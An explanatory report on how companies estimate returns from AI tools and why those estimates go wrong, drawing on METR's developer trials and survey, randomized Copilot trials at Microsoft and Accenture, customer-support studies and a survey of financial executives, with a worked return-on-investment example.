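# How mismeasured productivity gains could distort corporate AI investment and deployment decisions

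## How a company gets from AI use to an estimate of its return

The return on a company's AI spending is what the company gains from AI tools compared with what the tools cost it. Companies estimate this figure to decide how many licences to buy, how fast to spread the tools, how many people to employ and how much checking of AI output to require. They can rarely observe it directly, because accounts have no line for work that went faster. What managers tend to have is evidence from much earlier in the process, such as the share of staff who use a chatbot each week, or the hours those staff think they save. Several steps lie between that evidence and a profit:

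1. Employees use AI.
2. Particular tasks take them less time.
3. Their working week as a whole takes less time.
4. They turn the spare time into extra output that somebody values.
5. The extra output brings in revenue, or the firm spends less to produce the same amount.
6. Something remains after the firm has paid for the AI and for everything that came with it.

An estimate can go wrong at any of these steps, and in either direction.

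### Productivity and return on investment

Productivity is output per unit of input. Labor productivity counts only labor as the input, usually in hours, which can mislead. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) shows why with imaginary trench diggers in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* Alice's firm employs ten people who dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob's firm digs the same mile with two people and an excavator, so its labor productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so the two firms are equally efficient once it is counted. Carlos's firm, with two people and the same excavator, digs a mile and a half. It gets more out of the same resources, and total factor productivity measures that difference. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labor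 and capital do not explain, which is why the Bureau of Labor Statistics also calls it the "residual".

An AI subscription, like an excavator, can raise output per hour even if the firm would have done better to spend the money elsewhere. Return on investment accounts for the cost. It is benefits minus costs, divided by costs. A firm that spends $1 million and gets $1.5 million in benefits has a return of 50%.

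### From using AI to saving time

Many estimates start by asking people how much time AI saves them, and people recall this badly. Officials in a UK government trial of AI coding assistants reported savings that came to 56 minutes a day. According to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, the trial's own report warned that this total might be too high because savings on different tasks could overlap and respondents may have been optimistic. In an early 2025 trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, software developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points.

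Even with accurate records, a company needs a comparison group, because workloads change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health institutions, 1,809 of whom got an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. The adopters' weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8, but the other clinicians' visits fell further, from 26.3 to 24.5. After adjustment, Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that adoption was associated with 0.49 more visits a week. Most adopters had opted in, so part of that difference may come from the kind of clinician who volunteers. A manager who looked only at the adopters might have concluded that scribes slow doctors down. At a company whose sales are already growing, leaving out the comparison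 group would make the tool look more effective than it is.

Estimates of time saved also need to account for checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts a "stopwatch" view, which measures only how long a task takes, with a "ledger" view, which follows the work until somebody uses it. Two analysts use the same AI model to draft a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six minutes, but leaves two wrong figures for somebody else to find. Lijo calculates a break-even point for this trade-off by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with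 later.

A headline figure for time saved can omit even the time workers spend correcting AI output themselves. Workday, a business software vendor, surveyed 3,200 employees in November 2025, and 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. According to Quartz, Workday estimated that roughly 37% of that time was lost to correcting and rewriting AI output.

A time saving on one task is also a smaller percentage of a whole job. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 for the Bank of Korea. The largest saving they found for any task was 11.8%, in problem-solving and data analysis. Across all the work of people who had used AI in the past week, the saving was 3.8%, and across the whole workforce, including non-users, it was 1.4%. Workers reported these savings themselves, so the problem of recall applies here too. But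 even if their recall were perfect, a company that multiplied 11.8% by its total payroll would overestimate its saving.

### Why a speed gain usually exceeds the value gain

A speed gain is how much faster someone does a given task with AI than without it. A value gain is how much more useful work a person or firm produces with AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they do. The two differ because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up.

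METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who works eight hours a day and produces four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but does not speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each type of work, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests.

The engineer's measured productivity gain depends on which tasks are compared. The work the engineer did in a day before AI would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The work the engineer does in a day with AI would have taken twelve hours without it and now takes eight, a gain of 50%. Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or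 41%. The range widens quickly as the tool improves. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

Someone who looks back over a week and estimates how long it would all have taken by hand is computing the last and largest of these. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One of its authors began building personal apps once an AI coding agent could produce a working one at the first attempt. The agent cut the work from months to minutes, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. For tasks like these, the time saved can overstate the value by any factor, and even a small share of them can greatly inflate the estimate. METR calculates that a researcher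 who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand can report a speed gain of 3.9 times, however little the website matters.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They reported a median speed gain of 3 times, while the medians for three versions of the value question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These levels are uncertain because they are self-reports from a convenience sample, but the same people gave both kinds of answer, and METR had expected a wider gap. Developers in another METR study said they now attempted different types of tasks that suited AI's strengths. METR also estimated from transcripts that seven of its technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks they did with a coding agent, but it treated this result as a soft upper bound on their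 actual gain.

The ordering holds for people who divide their time to get the most value and have accurate beliefs about where AI helps. METR concedes that it could reverse when those beliefs are wrong. Windfall Trust's *Mismeasuring productivity and agents* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord has criticized the assumptions about how people value combinations of tasks. METR's economists replied that the main point holds under broader assumptions. A company that times only the tasks on last year's list will tend to understate the value gain, because it leaves out the benefit of shifting work towards whatever AI now does well.

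### From saved time to profit

Saved time goes first to the worker, who may not spend it on more work. Suh and Oh asked about changes in time and output separately and found a correlation of 0.008 between them, effectively zero. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Noise in both answers would pull the correlation towards zero, so the true link is probably somewhat stronger. Still, the data don't support the usual shortcut of valuing every saved hour at the hourly wage. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost*, argue that much depends on management, because staff have little room to turn a faster tool into more output if the firm's targets stay fixed. Britain's College of Policing, in *Benefit types*, classes time savings as "non-cash-releasing", meaning that they can be given a money value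 although no budget has shrunk.

Where workers do produce more, the next stage of the process may be unable to handle the extra output. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which AI drafts quickly and people must review the drafts. Faster drafting lengthens the reviewers' queue, and errors they miss return later as rework. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) calculates how speeding up some tasks affects a worker's total output. Suppose AI makes a worker five times faster at tasks that fill a tenth of the day, and the rest of the job has to keep pace with those tasks. The original day's work now takes 0.9 + 0.02 of a day, so output is multiplied by 1 / (0.9 + 0.02), a rise of 8.7%. If the worker can readily substitute the faster tasks for the slower ones, the same tool might raise output by 40%. The gain therefore depends mostly on how the job is structured, and a manager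 can infer little from the speed-up alone.

AI medical scribes are one of the few cases where researchers have traced the effects of AI use through to revenue. In the five-institution study, Rotenstein and colleagues found 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, half an extra visit a week, and about $167 a month in additional revenue per clinician. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) estimated the additional revenue at $3,044 a year per physician at one Californian health system, but could not tell how much of it came from more care and how much from different billing codes. Either would raise the hospital's income, but only more care is extra output. Neither figure is a profit, because neither study subtracted the price of the scribe.

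That price usually includes more than the licence. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) lists training, guidelines, security reviews, model approval and process integration, and adds that usage charges for AI agents can be highly variable. Rival firms can also buy the same tools, and competition may then lower prices and eliminate the gain. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), productivity on tasks "does not automatically scale into aggregate profits".

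### Errors that hide a gain

Most of the errors described so far make AI look better than it is. Others make it look worse, and a company that checks only for overestimates will miss them.

Quality is the most obvious gain that goes unmeasured. *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that improvements in quality, convenience and personalization are valuable to customers but hard to measure. A report with fewer mistakes still counts as one report. In Lijo's terms, the extra errors per task can be negative when the tool catches slips that the worker would have missed. Timing the task doesn't capture these avoided errors or the errors that AI adds.

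New kinds of work can also distort the estimate. Unlike Cadillac tasks, which are worth little, some tasks that used to be out of reach are worth a lot, and METR notes that speed measures fail to capture them. An analysis that nobody would have attempted before has no earlier completion time to compare with.

Revenue may also arrive late. Firms pay for training and reorganization at the start but benefit only after they have changed their workflows. Economists call this dip and recovery a productivity J-curve. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) argues that most current AI use still speeds up single tasks within an unchanged workflow, and that the larger gains will come from redesign. That may be right, but managers of a failing project could also promise later gains, and a company cannot distinguish the two cases from first-year accounts.

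### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 staff, who each cost $50 an hour and work 46 weeks a year. They report that AI saves each of them two hours a week.

| Step | Per worker, per week | Whole firm, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report a saving | 2 hours | $4.60 million |
| Timing the work shows half of that | 1 hour | $2.30 million |
| A fifth of it goes on corrections | 48 minutes | $1.84 million |
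| Half the rest becomes useful work | 24 minutes | $0.92 million |
| Licences | | −$0.36 million |
| Training and integration | | −$0.70 million |
| Result | | −$0.14 million |

The reported saving implies a return of nearly 1,200% if licences are the only cost counted, but the full calculation gives a loss of about 13%. The difference comes from several moderate adjustments that multiply together. One of them, the allowance for correcting AI output, is well below the share in Workday's survey.

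The loss is also sensitive to the assumptions. The firm would break even if 58% of the remaining time became useful work instead of half. If training and integration are one-off costs, the firm would have a surplus of $0.56 million in the second year. Unrecorded quality improvements worth just over $3 per worker per week would cancel the first-year loss. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* advises officials to model best, base and worst cases, for instance with AI cutting the time for a task by 15% or by 30%. For this firm, a similar range of cases would include both losses and gains.

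This uncertainty matters more for some decisions than for others. The firm might sensibly renew its licences whether the first-year return was slightly above or slightly below zero, but staffing decisions require a better estimate. The 2,000 hours a week that employees report equal the working time of 50 people on a 40-hour week, but only 400 of those hours turn into useful work, which is the time of ten people. A manager who cut 50 jobs based on the survey would be 40 people short. A company therefore needs to ask which decisions would change if its estimate were wrong.

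## Controlled trials, and what participants believed about their own speed

A company can't easily find out how wrong its estimate is, because nobody there knows how long last month's work would have taken without AI. Randomized trials provide a comparison by randomly assigning people or tasks to use the AI tool or go without it. Apart from luck, the two groups are alike, so researchers can attribute any further difference in outcome to the tool. If they also ask participants how much they think AI helped, they can compare the perceived and measured gains for the same people. The perception gap is the perceived gain minus the measured gain.

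### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The participants were 16 open-source developers who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

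Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

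Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. METR also offered outside experts money for accurate predictions. The 34 economics experts forecast a time saving of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts forecast 38%.

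Before any adjustment, tasks in the AI group took 34% longer on average. By chance, that group had been assigned tasks that developers expected to take slightly longer even without AI, so Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty. This reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%.

METR could measure a perception gap because the developers defined their tasks before random assignment determined whether they could use AI. If METR had counted finished tasks or lines of code instead, AI might have raised the count without producing more useful work, for instance by making code wordier. The developers also recorded their own times, which METR could compare with screen recordings, so they probably knew how long the work took but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. Companies ask staff to make the same judgment in surveys. The developers' forecasts were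 wrong about AI's effect but otherwise quite good, distinguishing long tasks from short ones and correlating at about 0.6 with actual times.

If we hold the believed speedup at 20% and apply the confidence interval to the measured effect, the perception gap is between 22 and 59 percentage points, which is large even if the true slowdown was very small.

The slowdown is surprising because the developers were free to ignore the AI. If they had noticed that it was wasting their time, they would presumably have stopped using it, and the average effect would have been close to zero. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. Developers who believed that AI was helping kept using it on tasks where it was not. A company that renews a tool because its staff feel faster could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

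The screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work by hand. Another said that work with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. They may therefore have mistaken some of the added comfort for speed. An employer might be glad to pay for that comfort, but it would not count as output.

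The slowdown does not generalize far. AI slowed developers more on tasks they already knew how to do, while one developer who had never used a particular feature of the code-tracking software Git thought AI had saved him three hours. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and those with more than 50 hours of experience with it seemed to be faster with AI, but there were too few data on them to be sure. Participants also knew they were in a trial, and some said this led them to overuse AI. A later reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, concluded that the data were compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns.

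The gap of about 40 points comes from 16 people using one generation of tools, so companies cannot use it to correct other estimates. Subtracting it from the threefold median speed gain in METR's 2026 survey, for example, would be unjustified.

### Why the repeat in late 2025 probably understates the benefit

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026. With AI allowed, returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger because of which developers and tasks had dropped out of the trial.

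The first difficulty was recruitment. By late 2025 many developers were using AI agents, which can carry out multi-step coding tasks with little supervision, and more of them refused to do half their work without AI. METR therefore lost the developers who expected the most from AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed to the recruitment problem.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI would cut the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two. AI would save 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving will be only 5%.

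Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they were assigned by coin flip to do without AI, and one finished none of these. If people abandon the most tedious of these tasks, the completed ones make work without AI look faster than it is.

Finally, developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited. A developer might start an agent, spend half an hour on an unrelated task, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. Recording all forty minutes against the first task would hide a gain, so ten is a better measure of labor, although it omits any time lost switching between tasks. METR considers these time records unreliable but judged the problem less severe than the missing people and tasks.

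All of these except the trouble with time records are selection effects, and the main ones push the estimate down. METR believes that they affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. Another reason for caution is that developers withheld the tasks where they *expected* AI to help most, and the first trial had shown that developers can badly misjudge how much it helps.

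TFD, a blogger, offers a partial check in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). TFD used METR's published data to separate tasks on which developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour from the rest. AI saved about 12% on the first group and 5% on the rest, so the forecasts had some predictive value. The largest estimate for any single developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favorable cases in the data, which raised the overall estimate from 6% to 20%. This rough exercise used assumptions that favored large speed-ups and gave no margins of error, and TFD does not present 20% as a best guess. It still suggests that selection could plausibly hide a substantial gain, but nowhere near a tripling of speed unless the missing cases were very different from the observed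 ones.

Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, noticed people citing the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure applies only to the ten returning developers, and METR does not regard it as a reliable estimate. It is also a reduction in time per task, which is equivalent to a 22% rise in output (1 / 0.82 = 1.22). METR's update contains no new comparison between measured times and what developers believed afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the perception gap has narrowed.

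### Comparing two models instead of AI with no AI

One way around these refusals is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

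METR chose the pilot's only task, so participants could not withhold tasks, and nobody had to give up AI. But the result is the ratio between two gains, and does not show how large either gain is. If Opus 4.6 makes people *u* times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, then Fable 5 makes them 1.8*u* times as fast. If *u* were 0.84, the speed implied by the slowdown in early 2025, Fable 5 would make people about 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI. If *u* were 1.5, the figure would be 2.7. If Opus 4.6 halved people's speed, even Fable 5 would leave them slightly slower than without AI. That last case is unlikely for current models, but the pilot alone does not rule it out.

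The comparison is more useful to a company that already has AI and is deciding whether to upgrade, though the company would still have to allow for price. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, puts the usage price of Fable 5 at twice that of Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's standard flagship. The 1.8 figure measures human time and excludes the computing bill. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured goal, in a research note that METR calls unpolished, so it may not apply to a developer's ordinary work.

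### Trials that companies ran on their own developers

METR's participants chose their own projects, whereas in most firms managers decide who gets a tool and staff decide how much to use it. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analyzed three trials run under those workplace conditions by Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies offered GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a person typed, to randomly selected developers. The outcome was the number of pull requests completed each week.

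In Microsoft's trial, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot had signed up after two weeks. Two reminder emails the following February raised that to 42.5%. Shortly afterwards, Microsoft ended the trial early because developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot too.

Cui and colleagues dealt with the low uptake by dividing the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in the share of each group that used the tool. If offering the tool raises a group's average output by 10%, and 40% of that group take it up while nobody in the other group does, the estimated effect on those who took it up is 25%. The 10% is the better guide for a manager who wants to know what will happen after buying licences for everyone, at least until more people use them.

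| Company | Developers | Trial period | Effect of adoption on pull requests (standard error) | Estimate without using the random offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | +27.4% (12.9) | +7.6% |
| Accenture | 320 | Jul to Dec 2023 | +17.9% (18.7) | +52.7% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Sept to Oct 2023 | +54.0% (42.6) | +1.7% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26.1% (10.3) | +6.2% |

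The combined estimate is a 26% rise, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant by itself. Accenture also abandoned a second experiment after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. Including that experiment's very noisy data lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

The last column of the table is close to what a company would get from its own records. It compares the change in output among developers who adopted Copilot with the change among those who had not, ignoring who was randomly offered access. This gives a much smaller gain than the trial at Microsoft and a much larger one at Accenture. Some of the difference is noise, and the two methods average over slightly different groups of developers. Even so, a manager could not safely assume that comparing volunteers with non-adopters always overstates a tool's benefit.

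If hours stay the same, 26% more tasks means about 21% less time per task. That is almost exactly the saving that the developers in METR's trial believed they had made in early 2025, when they had in fact slowed down. How the researchers counted output may explain part of the contrast. Becker and colleagues object that developers can split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues reply that the usual size of a pull request tends to be stable within one organization. That is reasonable for the autocomplete tools of 2022 and 2023, but less clearly so for agents that can write a whole pull request.

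The participants also differed in experience. Less experienced developers at Microsoft tended to gain more, whereas METR had deliberately recruited experts. Michels and colleagues conjecture that the kind of code matters most, with real gains on new projects but smaller gains, or even losses, on mature ones. They found no study designed to test this. METR's second trial is weak evidence against it, because the new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, yet their estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers'. These estimates have wide confidence intervals and are subject to a lot of selection, so they can't settle the matter.

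Cui and colleagues also had some data on quality. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a given pull request rose by about 10%, which suggests that quality held up. But at Accenture, the share of compilations that succeeded fell by 17%. Both measures are indirect. A reviewer may approve code that causes trouble a year later, and a failed compilation may only mean that the developer was experimenting.

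### Customer support and office work

The best-known evidence on customer support comes from the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), they followed 5,179 support agents as the agents' company introduced an AI assistant that helped with conversations. Agents received the assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with access resolved about 14% more issues per hour. The gains were largest for newer and less skilled agents and small for the most experienced.

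As Cui and colleagues point out, this was a staged rollout, not a randomized trial. If managers had given the assistant first to teams that were already improving, the comparison would overstate AI's effect. But the study followed thousands of people doing their ordinary work, and it found that fewer agents left their jobs, a benefit that timing individual conversations would miss. Lower turnover saves a company money on hiring and training replacements, regardless of any change in issues per hour.

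*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The paper notes that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved, so the extra speed did not obviously harm customers. The paper's own evidence suggests that AI can disrupt how the best agents work. A company that sees an average gain could therefore require the tool even for people who do better without it.

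Most office jobs have no output as easy to count as a resolved customer support issue. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how people spent their time. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers, half of whom were randomly assigned to receive Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. The trial lasted six months at each firm.

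Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. Being offered Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours on average, and using it in at least half of all weeks reduced it by 3.6 hours. Some evidence suggested that regular users also finished documents 5% to 25% faster. Their time in meetings did not change, although they used Copilot most in meetings.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on 56 of the firms, found that time in meetings rose significantly at as many firms as it fell. The researchers had expected that it might rise or fall, because people can use AI summaries to skip meetings but may also hold more of them if AI makes them more useful. A rise could therefore be a benefit or a waste, and the activity records that Microsoft's software collected don't show which.

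For the same reason, spending 3.6 fewer hours on email does not mean 3.6 hours of extra output. Dillon and colleagues could not see the content of anyone's work, and they found only small, statistically insignificant increases in the number of documents people wrote. They acknowledge that they gave up a clear measure of productivity to study a wide range of jobs.

Usage also varied widely between firms, with workers using Copilot in an average of 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm predicted their usage better than their previous work habits did. Training or management may be responsible, but the data do not show which. An average across the 66 firms is therefore a weak forecast for any one of them.

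Microsoft sells both Copilot products and employs some of the researchers on both studies. The results therefore deserve some caution, although the researchers did publish the low uptake and the unchanged meeting time.

### Teams, learning and newer models

All these trials compare people in the same organizations, or on the same projects, at the same time. That makes the comparison fair, but it also means the trials can't measure effects that AI has on everyone at once. In the Copilot trial, a typical worker had only one close colleague with a licence, so teams had little reason to reorganize around the tool. If the largest gains come from redesigning how a team works, these trials will miss them.

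Measuring individual developers can miss costs in the same way. A developer who writes code faster with AI may create extra work for a reviewer in the comparison group, which would slow that group down and make AI look better than it is. Michels and colleagues cite team records in which the time spent on code review rose by 441%, though that figure does not come from a randomized trial, and such a large rise may have other causes too.

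Learning to use AI tools takes longer than most trials last. Cui and colleagues found signs that the benefit of Copilot grew as developers got used to it, but only in estimates that did not use the random offer of access. The randomized data were too noisy to confirm it. In METR's first trial, leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that developers only needed a few days' practice, but it is much weaker evidence about what a year's practice would do. None of these trials ran long enough to show whether people lose skills when they rely on AI, or whether code written quickly is expensive to maintain.

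The tools have also changed faster than researchers can publish. Cui and colleagues released a paper in June 2025 about the Copilot of 2022 and 2023. METR published its first trial within weeks of finishing it, but the models it tested are now far behind current ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Their evidence comes from evaluations of the models, so it doesn't translate directly into productivity at a company, but it does make the 19% slowdown a poor guide to what developers would experience with today's tools. The perception gap might have changed too, but there is less reason to expect it to vanish, because better models don't help developers remember how long the work used to take.

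Controlled trials need people who are willing to work without AI, and they are becoming scarce. Microsoft had this problem with its trial in 2023, and METR had it in 2025. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to agree to work without AI. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less opportunity to choose which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and METR would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

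## Surveys of workers and executives

A company that can't run a trial can still ask people what AI has done for them. Surveys are cheap, they can cover a whole economy, and nobody has to give up AI to take part. But respondents have to judge how their work would have gone without AI, and developers in METR's first trial got that judgment wrong. Surveys have also produced figures that seem impossible to reconcile, from a tripling of speed to no effect at nine firms in ten. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers asked different questions.

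### METR's survey of technical workers

The threefold speed gain comes from the survey that METR ran between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked them one question about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three more questions were about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable":

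- How many months would it have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, with the same skills but no AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For a team of 100, that is like adding 40 to 100 people, whereas a threefold gain would be like adding 200.

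METR designed the months and fraction questions to be roughly equivalent, so someone who would have needed two months should say they would have produced half the value. But the answers differed noticeably. METR had also expected the question about copies to produce higher numbers than the one about months, because several people lose time coordinating, but it found no clear sign of this. Respondents probably had no settled figure in mind, and the wording helped determine their answers.

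METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial provides a rough check on the 2025 figure because it took place at about that time. Developers in the trial had expected to work about 1.3 times as fast with AI, but they slowed down. The survey had different respondents and asked about value rather than speed, although METR thinks the two were close in the trial because developers did not seem to change which tasks they did. Even so, respondents' recollections of early 2025 are closer to what developers in the trial believed at the time than to what METR measured.

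The sample came from GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, and METR's staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its staff and contacts. People who have thought a lot about AI, or who have unusual views on it, may be more willing to finish a long survey. Half of the respondents regularly used the coding agent Claude Code, and those who used AI more reported larger gains. The medians are therefore probably higher than they would be for technical workers in general.

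METR looked for careless answers by giving respondents points for suspicious ones, such as allocating at least 150% of their working time or giving answers to the months and copies questions that differed at least threefold. It removed the 10 people out of 359 who scored more than five points. About a third of respondents had no suspicious answers, and the different value measures were moderately correlated. This is some evidence that people took the questions seriously, but respondents can be consistent and still be wrong, as the developers in METR's first trial were when they gave similar estimates before and after the work.

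METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. METR leans slightly towards thinking that this made the estimates more accurate, but the staff could also have overcorrected. Alternatively, their work may differ from other people's, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. A future survey could tell a random half of its respondents about the trial before asking for their estimates. This would show how much knowing about the trial lowers people's estimates, but not which estimates are right.

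METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed a gain of at least ten times on two or more value questions. Two had public work that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more made claims that did not fit METR's sense of what AI agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was better described as one of speed or quantity than of value. The other two gave too little information to judge. METR could not confirm a tenfold value gain in any of the seven cases, which is a reason to discount the largest claims. These respondents have almost no influence on the medians, which would be the same whether they had claimed ten times or a hundred.

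In answer to another question, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to avoid losing access to AI for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence because answers varied enormously and it had to use an AI model to estimate salaries. An employee's answer also leaves out most of the benefit to the employer. METR suggests asking employers what they would pay, and removing some respondents' access for a month so that their answers have consequences.

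METR mainly advises companies to define the productivity gain carefully and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may give better-grounded estimates than the people using the AI tools. Executives who can see a firm's accounts might seem even better placed to estimate the gain.

### Two estimates from the same executives

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers (CFOs), conducted for Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The main survey ran from November 11 to December 16, 2025, according to the researchers' summary, *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026).

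The executives estimated how AI had changed various aspects of their business in 2025, including output per worker, revenue and employment. On average, they said that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8%. Baslandze and colleagues compared this reported gain with an implied gain, which they calculated from the same executives' other answers:

implied gain = percentage change in revenue due to AI − percentage change in employment due to AI

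If a CFO thinks AI raised revenue by 3% and reduced headcount by 1%, the implied gain in revenue per worker is about 4%. The average implied gain for 2025 was 0.6%, a third of the reported gain. Large firms (at least 500 employees) reported 2.1% more output per worker but 1.0% more revenue. For smaller firms, the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. The average effect on headcount was close to zero in both groups, so nearly all of the difference between the reported and implied gains comes from the answers about revenue.

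Neither gain was measured. The researchers calculated the implied gains from the executives' own estimates of AI's effect on revenue and employment, although Estrada (2026), in *CFOs believe AI is paying off. Researchers aren’t so sure—yet*, writes that they used "actual revenue and employment data". A CFO can look up how much revenue rose, but has to guess how much of the rise came from AI. Comparing 1.8% with 0.6% therefore compares two perceptions, whereas METR's trial compared perceptions with recorded working times.

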